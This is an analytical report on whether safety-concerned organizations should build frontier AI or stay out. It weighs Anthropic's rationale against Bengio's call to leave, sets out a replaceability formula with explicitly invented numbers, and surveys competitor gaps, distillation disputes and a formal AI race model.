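# Whether a safety-minded organization should build frontier AI or stay out: the beliefs that decide it

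## The choice, and how the two options can be compared

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic's founders believe that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and they give that danger as a reason for building it. They expect that someone will build it and would rather it were someone careful. Other people share the fear but refuse to train such models. Instead, they test the systems that companies build, press for laws, protest outside the companies' offices, or do research that doesn't need a frontier model.

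People who see similar danger in AI can still disagree about whether to build it or stay out. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's future, but he took a job at Anthropic anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create deep learning, the method behind current AI, has a similar fear. His letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) asks the people who learned from that research to leave those companies. The two disagree about what rivals would do if careful people stayed away, whether a careful company changes how the others behave, and how much anyone can achieve from outside.

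In this report, building means founding or running a frontier developer in order to reduce AI risk. Abstaining means declining to train frontier models, whether by never starting, by stopping, or by working only on other things. Insiders are people who work for a frontier developer, and everyone else is an outsider. Each strategy has a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to the result its backers want. For example, a builder might plan to stay near the frontier, find a safety method that works, publish it, and see rivals adopt it, a plan that works only if every step succeeds.

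A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose a builder would quit on learning that rivals would have moved two years more slowly without the company. The company's effect on its rivals' speed is then a crux for that builder, but not for a colleague who would carry on regardless. Most of the cruxes in this dispute concern a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the organization had acted otherwise, which nobody can observe.

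### Why Anthropic's founders chose to build

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had clashed personally. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2021) reported raising $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and promised research on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. The plan included capability work from the start, as Dario Amodei's statement in the announcement also set the goal of building and deploying more capable systems.

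Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest early account of the reasoning. It argues mainly that safety research has to happen on frontier models, which requires an institution that can both train such models and put safety first. It gives four reasons. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps correct its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how a method's behavior changes as models grow, because the models they worry about do not exist yet. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from large models. A footnote adds that renting access to another company's model is not enough, since studying a model's internal workings or retraining it requires having the model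 in-house.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same essay that this kind of research could speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. To limit the harm, the company said, it generally did not publish its capability research, and after training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and held back a public release until the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also said it planned to commit publicly to going past certain levels of capability only if it could meet matching safety standards. Those commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards go with which dangerous capabilities.

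Even if all four supporting claims are true, they show only that somebody careful needs deep access to frontier models, not that a new company has to supply it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators permanent access to its models, much like an employee's, which would give outsiders some of what the 2023 essay reserved for developers. One could still argue for a new company on the grounds that outsiders get such access only where a developer is willing to grant it. That is a different argument, about how labs behave toward the rest of the world, and the 2023 essay hardly makes it. Andy Matuschak complained of this gap in reading notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, saying that the essay discusses neither the incentives to accelerate that would act on founders, funders and staff, nor whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's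 safety work.

Later statements partly fill this gap by giving reasons to build beyond access to large models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its model, calls the strategy "a calculated bet". The argument is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to start a race to the top, in the hope that a safety-minded leader will make rivals compete on safety. The case for building therefore also depends on whether others would develop powerful AI anyway, and whether competitors would follow a good example.

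### Ways of working outside

Organizations that don't build frontier AI can do many other kinds of work. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies follow their own rules. Others set standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards to set safety benchmarks for AI companies. Nolan quotes him as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

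Other outsiders want governments to act. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* on an open letter that also asks for breaches involving AI to be made public. Some outsiders protest. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. According to Nolan, one of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier.

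Independent research is a slower route. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, on a team that investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive and how fast, large, and dangerous the change would be. The team did not need a frontier model for this work. It wrote for readers who did not trust its staff and wanted to check the argument, which would be harder for a company with a product to sell.

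An organization could also build a different kind of AI. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could serve as monitors and guardrails for the goal-directed agents other companies sell. This option is close to the line between building frontier AI and staying out. Such a system can be useful as a guardrail without matching the frontier in every ability. But Bengio has since argued that the same design could yield a capable agent, and an organization that trained one at frontier scale would be a frontier developer, with the drawbacks that brings. If the organization stays small, its safer design may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models improve quickly.

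Many outsiders want what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means finding ways to slow or halt frontier development, above all through globally enforceable agreements. He reports an argument that people with this aim belong outside the AI companies, because restraint means restraining those companies and they have strong incentives to resist. He agrees that restraint is important but doubts that the conclusion follows. A developer can aid restraint by supporting regulation, sharing evidence of danger and showing other firms what a good test looks like. He also argues that part of the purpose of a pause is to give time for technical work on making frontier systems safe.

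### Four decisions that people run together

There are four separate questions about Anthropic: whether it should have been founded, whether it should continue, whether it should close, and whether a particular person should work there. Each has its own counterfactual, so an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

When founders decide whether to start a lab, they are comparing a world with the company to a world without it. In the world without it, their labor and the investors' money go elsewhere, and rivals face one less competitor. This is also the point at which the founders know least. In 2021, for example, nobody could say whether Anthropic would lead its industry or trail it, and its influence on other developers depended heavily on its position.

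A company that already builds frontier AI decides again with each model whether to continue. Stopping now would not undo whatever its founding did to the race. If it continues, it can also choose its speed. Some insiders say they want pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can catch up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. But a company may not slow down if its rivals don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, concludes that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but treats the rest of its pacing proposal as something to do only if the whole industry does.

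When a lab shuts down, its staff, computers and customers may well go to competitors. Carlsmith holds that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with today's knowledge. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone in the world as it is. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone, but by this he means turning to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, rather than liquidating. This would keep the staff together and preserve some of the standing the company earned at the frontier, so the company would lose a good deal less than if it closed.

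The right decision about taking a job at an AI company can differ from the verdict on the company itself. Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does more good than harm does not by itself decide the matter for him. He reasons that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm, as he thinks it does for some safety researchers at companies he rates well below Anthropic. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that "it's complicated". It says such a role may be the most useful thing some readers could do, while other roles at the same companies may be extremely harmful. Bengio tells safety-minded staff to leave. According to Fortune, some departing employees have been asking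 former colleagues whether they want to keep contributing their labor to the companies.

The confusion weakens arguments. A safety team's excellent work is a reason for a researcher to join that team, but it is weak evidence about whether investors should have funded the company. Similarly, starting a company may have been a mistake even if closing it suddenly now would send its staff to less careful rivals.

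### Carlsmith's comparison of the world with and without Anthropic

Carlsmith argues briefly that Anthropic does good overall. He says frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain valuable things, and are sometimes the only ones that can. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and he judges that their value outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, speeding up progress and contributing to reckless deployment. He also feels worse about the current AI landscape when he pictures it without Anthropic.

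The valuable things he lists are specific enough to check: setting good industry practices and pushing for them; doing safety research on frontier models and giving away the results; studying frightening behavior in models and showing it to others; switching at the right time to large-scale safety research done by AI systems; arguing for the right regulations and pauses; explaining the technical situation to the public and to officials; and raising the alarm if necessary. The first, norm-setting, means causing other developers to adopt a practice they otherwise wouldn't have, or to drop one they would have kept. Several of the others matter only if people outside the company listen.

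Carlsmith then weakens his own case in two places. First, he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does these things at a serious cost to its commercial success, especially a crippling one. That removes much of the list, because although a company can publish a safety paper at little expense, campaigning for a pause in its own industry could cost it most of its revenue. Second, anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its current staff would be doing instead. If the company has drawn together a large share of the people who care about safety, then without it those people would be in nonprofits, in governments and at other developers. He counts this concentration of talent as one of the arguments that Anthropic may do net harm, and as a reason that imagining its absence could mislead.

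The second reservation is serious because people who imagine the present industry without Anthropic are likely to notice the missing careful company but overlook the safety teams its employees might have built elsewhere. The comparison also leaves open when the company is removed. Its published research, its example and the pressure it put on rivals would remain if it disappeared today, but not if it had been removed in 2021, in which case the rivals themselves might also be different.

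The comparison addresses the right question, but Carlsmith's answer is one informed person's judgment, made when he was about to join Anthropic, and he presents it as no more than that. He says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good on balance. He also thinks AI's ordinary medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway.

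### The comparison as a formula

Carlsmith gives no numbers, but his comparison can be written as one between the probability of an AI catastrophe if a group of people builds frontier AI and the probability if the same people abstain. On this measure, building is the better choice when the first probability is lower. All the gains and harms can then be measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. For example, a fall from 10 percent to 9 percent is a gain of one point.

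Building wins if

**k(n + s + p) > a(1 − r) + o**

The left side is the lab's contribution to safety, discounted for the chance that the lab fails the people relying on it. The right side is the harm from the lab's capability progress that others would not have caused anyway, plus the good that its people and money would have done elsewhere. The table gives each term, the belief that affects it most, and an invented value for a worked example. The values are only there to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

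| Term | Meaning | Beliefs that bear on it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Risk removed through norm-setting | How far a leading developer sets the industry's norms | 1.0 |
| s | Risk removed through the lab's safety research | Whether such research needs a frontier lab; how much time is left | 0.8 |
| p | Risk removed through better policy | Whether regulation needs insiders' expertise; who is believed | 0.6 |
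| k | Chance that the lab keeps its commitments | Whether its promises hold under commercial pressure | 0.5 |
| a | Risk added by the lab's capability progress, before any discount | What another competitor does to the race; how much time is left | 3 |
| r | Replaceability, the share of that progress others would supply anyway | Whether others would build the same thing | 0.7 |
| o | Risk the same people and money would remove outside | How effective outside work is; how much time is left; who is believed | 0.6 |

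The gains n, s and p add up to 2.4 points. With an even chance that the lab keeps its word, the left side is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. On the right side, others would have made 70 percent of the lab's progress anyway, so the lab is responsible for 30 percent of the harm, which is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Adding the 0.6 points of lost outside work gives 1.5, so abstaining is better by 0.3 points.

If others would instead have supplied 90 percent of the progress, with the other numbers unchanged, the harm falls to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, the right side falls to 0.9, and building wins by the same 0.3 points. The two sides are equal at r = 0.8. In general, the break-even replaceability is 1 − [k(n + s + p) − o] / a, and any higher value favors building. Replaceability is therefore a crux for two people who agree on every other number but disagree over whether rivals would have supplied 70 or 90 percent of what the lab did,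 because they should give opposite advice.

Trust in the lab can also be a crux. With r at 0.7, building breaks even when k reaches 0.625. The argument that someone else would do it anyway can't justify building by a lab nobody should trust, because it only removes an objection to building. Even if rivals would have made all of the lab's progress without it, so that r = 1 and the harm falls to zero, building still has to beat the outside work, which with these numbers takes a k above 0.25.

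The gains have to be net of what others would have done. People who argue for building often apply replaceability to the harm but forget to apply it to the gains. If a rival would have trained the same model, a rival or a university might also have published some of the same safety research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lab's research removes 1.6 points of risk and that others would have produced half of it. Then s is 0.8, and entering 1.6 would credit the lab with research that others would have done anyway.

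Three of the terms, r, s and o, also depend on where the founders would otherwise have gone. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept advancing its models, which raises r. They might also have done safety research there, which lowers the net value of s. They would have given up little outside work by founding Anthropic, so o is small. If they had instead left for universities and nonprofits, r would be lower and o higher. A consistent estimate assumes the same alternative for every term. Using the high r from the first case while ignoring the safety research they might have done at OpenAI makes building look better than it is.

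For a company that already exists, the money spent on founding it drops out of the comparison because it is gone under every option. If the company would close and lose its staff to rivals, *r* is high and *o* is low, which makes continuing look better than founding did. If it would stop training but keep its researchers together for public safety work, *o* is much higher. For one job applicant, each term shrinks to the difference that one person makes, and *a* can be close to zero for someone who does only safety work, or substantial for a gifted engineer who works on training methods.

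The single k is the crudest part of the formula, because it counts every gain as zero if the lab breaks its commitments. A published safety method still works after the company that found it has abandoned its promises, so k discounts s too much. A broken promise can also do harm, because rivals who see a leader drop a safeguard may feel free to drop theirs, and k therefore discounts n too little.

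A more serious problem arises when the lab is least reliable in the situations where it matters most. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* sorts possible futures by how hard safety turns out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are nearly sufficient, and the stakes of what the company does are lower. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible and concentrated research can prevent it, so s is large. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's task would be to prove this and warn the world's institutions so that they stop the development of such AI. This last task would demand the greatest sacrifice from a company that sells AI, and Carlsmith hesitates to count on labs to make such sacrifices.

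Averaging the possible gain and k separately overstates the expected gain when the lab is less likely to keep its word in the worlds where it could remove more risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two worlds are equally likely. In the easy world, the lab could remove 0.8 points of risk and has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. In the hard world, it could remove 4.0 points, but under pressure the chance is 20 percent. The average possible gain is 2.4 points and the average k is 0.5, as in the base example, which put the left side at 1.2. But the expected gain is the average of 0.64 and 0.8, or 0.72. That is less than the 0.9 on the right side, so building is the worse option even at r = 0.9.

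There is also no term for the ability to change course. An experiment that is easy to end is worth more than its expected result, because a person who sees it going badly can stop. Carlsmith treats his own move as such an experiment and says he will leave if he concludes it was a mistake. Changing course is harder for a company with shareholders and more than 5,000 employees, and Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when it should, given its commercial momentum.

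Measuring only catastrophe risk also leaves out diseases that AI might help cure sooner and smaller harms along the way. The verdict is more precise than the inputs allow, since the margin in the base example is 0.3 points and nobody can estimate any of the seven terms that finely. The formula also doesn't account for who agreed to bear the risk. Carlsmith judges Anthropic good on balance but also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, an objection that applies whatever the values of k and r.

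## Whether others would build the same thing anyway

People who defend building often say that if they don't build powerful AI, someone else will. In the formula, this belief sets the value of r, the lab's replaceability. The argument works only if others can build the same thing, will build it, would finish about as soon, and would do it less safely. If rivals would take five years longer, for example, the lab that builds first leaves everyone five fewer years to prepare. Getting there first also gains nothing for safety if rivals would be just as careful.

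Whether others can build frontier AI depends on money, chips and skilled people. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, concludes that computing power matters most in determining who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Only a handful of very rich companies could therefore build the same thing.

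The evidence for the claim that others will build frontier AI anyway is what companies say, what they spend, and what they did before they had an example to follow. Carlsmith points out that some developers say they intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does. The history is less clear-cut. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google made a rival chatbot a priority only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A company can have everything it needs to build a product and still wait for someone else to prove that it is commercially worthwhile. By 2026 everyone has that proof, so the claim is much better supported now than it was when Dario Amodei worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI, which Carlsmith gives as an example of Anthropic's researchers having sped up capabilities. The claim also assumes that governments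 won't step in, and an enforced international limit would make it false.

Whether other developers would finish about as soon depends partly on how far apart the developers are, which outsiders can measure. Testing the claim about safety requires comparing the lab with whoever would take its place, who may not be the most reckless company in the field. If Anthropic's customers moved to Google, the comparison would be with Google's safeguards, but if they moved to a model that anyone can download and modify, the safeguards could be much weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

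### A model, a company, a team and an employee

A model is replaceable if a rival would soon have released one about as capable. A company is replaceable if others would have made up for everything it adds to capabilities over the years, including the ideas rivals take from it. A founding team is replaceable if other people would have started a similar company without them. An employee is replaceable if the next applicant would do the job about as well.

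A lab can be replaceable even when one of its engineers is not. Suppose an engineer is about to discover a training method that nobody else would find for two years. If her lab closes, she joins a rival and discovers it there, and the frontier advances almost as before. If she leaves AI for good, the method arrives two years late, however many people apply for her old job. Conversely, a lab with a hundred good applicants for every post loses little when one of them declines, even if no other company would do what that lab does.

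Founders and companies can differ in the same way. Perhaps nobody else would have started a company like Anthropic in 2021, but r for the company could still be high if its founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI.

Estimating r for a company involves comparing the actual rate of AI progress with the rate without that company, which can't be observed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Suppose one lab contributes 5 of those 14 points, but the top score would still have risen by 13 without it. Others would then have made up 4 of the 5 points, so r is 0.8.

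Suppose that three labs contribute all 14 points, and that r is 0.8 for each lab taken alone. If all three had stayed out, smaller developers might have managed only 6 points, so r for the three together is 6/14, or about 0.43. Each lab can truthfully say that its own absence would change little, even though most of the progress depends on the three together. The argument that someone else will build it anyway is therefore much weaker against an agreement that covers all the leading labs than against one lab stopping alone.

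### How close the developers are

In October 2026 the top models from three companies were within three points of each other on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At 14 points a year, three points is about two and a half months of progress. The gap is also smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5, a model from April, was 155 to 166. Google had caught up quickly. Its early September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 157.

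Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software tasks. The next versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie for the lead on the index, but the gap between them was larger on Epoch AI's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models on that work by the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. None met it, but Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent.

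A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had found the two companies' previous models tied at 65 percent. But one employer's tasks are a narrow sample, and another test put the same models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. A lab can be level with its rivals overall and still have, for a few months, a model that none of them can match at some kinds of work.

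Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, show how fast labs with less money can follow. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This method counts an open model as caught up once the older leading model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The longer estimate fits better with the average gap of 8 points, which equals nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate.

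The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity in October.

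Analysts agree less on whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the time open-weight developers take to catch up has halved with each new era of AI. They needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, they passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. But these figures measure the time taken to reach the model that began each era, and the leaders have advanced further by then. Epoch AI instead compares followers with the frontier as it moves, and found that the average lag rose slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026.

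In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which made the gap look smaller. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that only ten weeks earlier Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Yet Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on just 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list. Cloutier and colleagues found that it could outscore Fable 5 on their tests too, but still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

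### Why a close race doesn't prove replaceability

All of these gaps come from a world in which followers can learn from the leaders. Without the leaders, the followers might have been much slower. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and sells it widely, and the others work out how to copy it. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. Just learning that something is possible can also persuade a company to invest in it.

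According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models use more computing power to answer a question. This suggests that without OpenAI's o1, reasoning models would have arrived months later rather than years later, although publishing research is a much smaller commitment than putting a company's budget behind it.

Staff also carry methods from one lab to another, and one lab's success makes it easier for the others to raise money. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since the general release of Claude Code, its coding agent, in May 2025, and investors deciding whether to back a competing agent can see that growth. Labs copy each other's strategies too. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason.

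scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Neither number gives r, which depends on how long the follower would have taken with no leader to learn from. The followers might have been slower than the measured lag suggests, because they would have had less to copy. They might also have been faster, because they could have hired the leader's staff and rented its chips.

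### Distillation

Followers learn most directly from leaders through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. This takes little data by the field's standards. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and thinks MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competitors.

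American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale and in disguise. According to Just Security, Anthropic revealed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies of distillation, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory lists the models each company targeted. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, as Caixin Global's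 *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reported.

China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Chinese Embassy denied similar charges that spring, adding that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights," as quoted in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Both sides can be partly right, since distillation can be standard while using fake accounts to get around a seller's terms is not.

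The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents can show that distillation is widespread, but not how good the Chinese models would be without it.

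Epoch AI comes closer to the second view. Its rough guess is that distillation can cut a follower's computing needs several-fold, which helps a great deal but doesn't close a tenfold gap. Small models also learn less of what a strong one can do. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Developers who want models that reason well across many settings still have to run their own large-scale training by trial and error. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

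Even on the lower estimate, the harm from a leader's progress, *a* in the formula, has to include the progress that distillation gives to followers. Anyone who cites a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers as proof that others would have got there anyway is partly counting Anthropic's own work as evidence that Anthropic is replaceable. However, the agencies listed GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude, so without Anthropic the same developers would have had other models to train on. A leader can reduce the effect by keeping its strongest models for itself or for selected customers, but it then gives up some of the sales that pay for its place at the frontier.

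### Ordinary in capabilities, unusual in safety

The case for building holds only if r, the share of a lab's capability gains that others would have supplied anyway, is high and the equivalent share for its safety gains is low. Otherwise, the lab either speeds up a technology that its founders fear or adds little to safety.

Customers pay for capable models, so many companies try to supply them. Few customers pay for a published safety method, and almost nobody pays a company to warn the public about its own product. A lab that publishes safety methods and warns the public may therefore be nearly alone in doing so, even if it sells much the same models as everyone else.

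The qualities that make a lab important for safety tend to make it important for capabilities too. Research that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Exceptional researchers are hard to replace in either kind of work. A lab's influence over rivals and officials depends partly on having models that others lack, and the more such models it has, the harder its capability work is to replace. A lab can try to match the frontier without passing it, as Anthropic did when it held back the first Claude, but commercial success makes this harder.

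Claude Code is a good test, because it is where Anthropic looks least replaceable. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with being the first to get both the model and the software around it right. They write that most experts date the era of agents from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.2, scored higher on their tests, but its coding product was cruder and the company was busy with side projects such as web browsers. OpenAI could evidently match the model, but it was not yet matching the product, which brought in the revenue and gave other companies something to catch up with.

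A company can therefore have both properties to a degree, but it can't count on keeping them. The combination is most plausible in a lab that sells the same things as its rivals, a little later, and spends the proceeds on safety work they neglect. Anthropic fit that description better in 2022 than it has since releasing Claude Code.

### Where the people and money would go

If a leading lab closed, other companies would use its chips. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so rivals that took over the lab's data centers could test more of their own ideas. Customers would also take their spending elsewhere, some to OpenAI or Google and others to open-weight models, which can cost up to 50 times less for routine work, according to a Mozilla executive quoted by Axios. So r is probably high for chips and customers.

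It is harder to predict where the staff would go if the lab closed. Competitors would make them offers, and Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Engineers who joined for the work or the salary could take similar jobs at those competitors. People who joined because they fear the technology might prefer a nonprofit, a government or another career. If the most gifted engineers are also among the most worried, closing the lab would slow progress more than you would expect from the number of people who left the field.

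If a safety-minded lab disappeared, where its investors' money went instead would depend on the timing. In 2021 Anthropic had a research plan and no product, and some of the money it raised might never have gone to another frontier developer. Investors who buy shares in a large AI company in 2026 can easily buy shares in a different one, so their money is much more likely than Anthropic's early funding to go to another developer anyway.

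Work outside the labs is replaceable too, and people who favor abstaining can forget to account for this. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis, scaling01 and *How far behind are open models* all measured roughly the same gap between leaders and followers. Without any one of them, we would have less detail and one fewer cross-check, but we would still know that the lag is a matter of months. Grading models by hand on real work takes more effort than running standard benchmarks, so groups that do it may be harder to replace. A researcher considering an outside job should ask who would do it otherwise, just as an engineer considering a lab job should.

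The correction can change the decision. In the invented example, the lost outside work was worth 0.6 points. If others would have done half of it anyway, its net value is 0.3 points. The right side of the formula then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, which makes building and abstaining equal.

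## What one more competitor does to the race

A new lab can change the risk of catastrophe by changing how its rivals behave, whatever it builds itself. They may hurry for fear of losing customers to it, or test less. They may also slow down if they trust the newcomer to do the same. This effect is separate from replaceability. Even if rivals would have built everything the lab built (r = 1), they might have built it more slowly and carefully without the lab.

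The effect on rivals therefore belongs on the right side of the formula, without the discount for replaceability. In the invented example with r at 0.9, building was better than abstaining by 0.3 points. If the lab's presence also makes rivals hasty enough to add 0.4 points of risk, abstaining is better by 0.1 points. If its presence makes them less hasty, the reduction in risk is subtracted from the right side. Safety practices that rivals copy from the lab already count under n, so including them here would count them twice.

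### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

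A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much teams mind losing to each other. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the largest possible difference in skill when μ = 1, and a quarter of that difference when μ = 4.

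Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The most capable team wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. If the leader chooses safety level s and is ahead by Δ in capability, the runner-up can win only by accepting a safety level of s − Δ or less. Losing gives it a payoff of (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

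Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the probability of disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it as follows:

**Risk = 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)]** when μ is less than e

**Risk = 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ]** when μ is e or more

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 42 percent with two teams (1 − 0.667 + 0.083) and about 53 percent with three (1 − 0.5 + 0.031). The third team raises the risk because it reduces the average gap between the best two teams, μ/(n + 1), from a third to a quarter.

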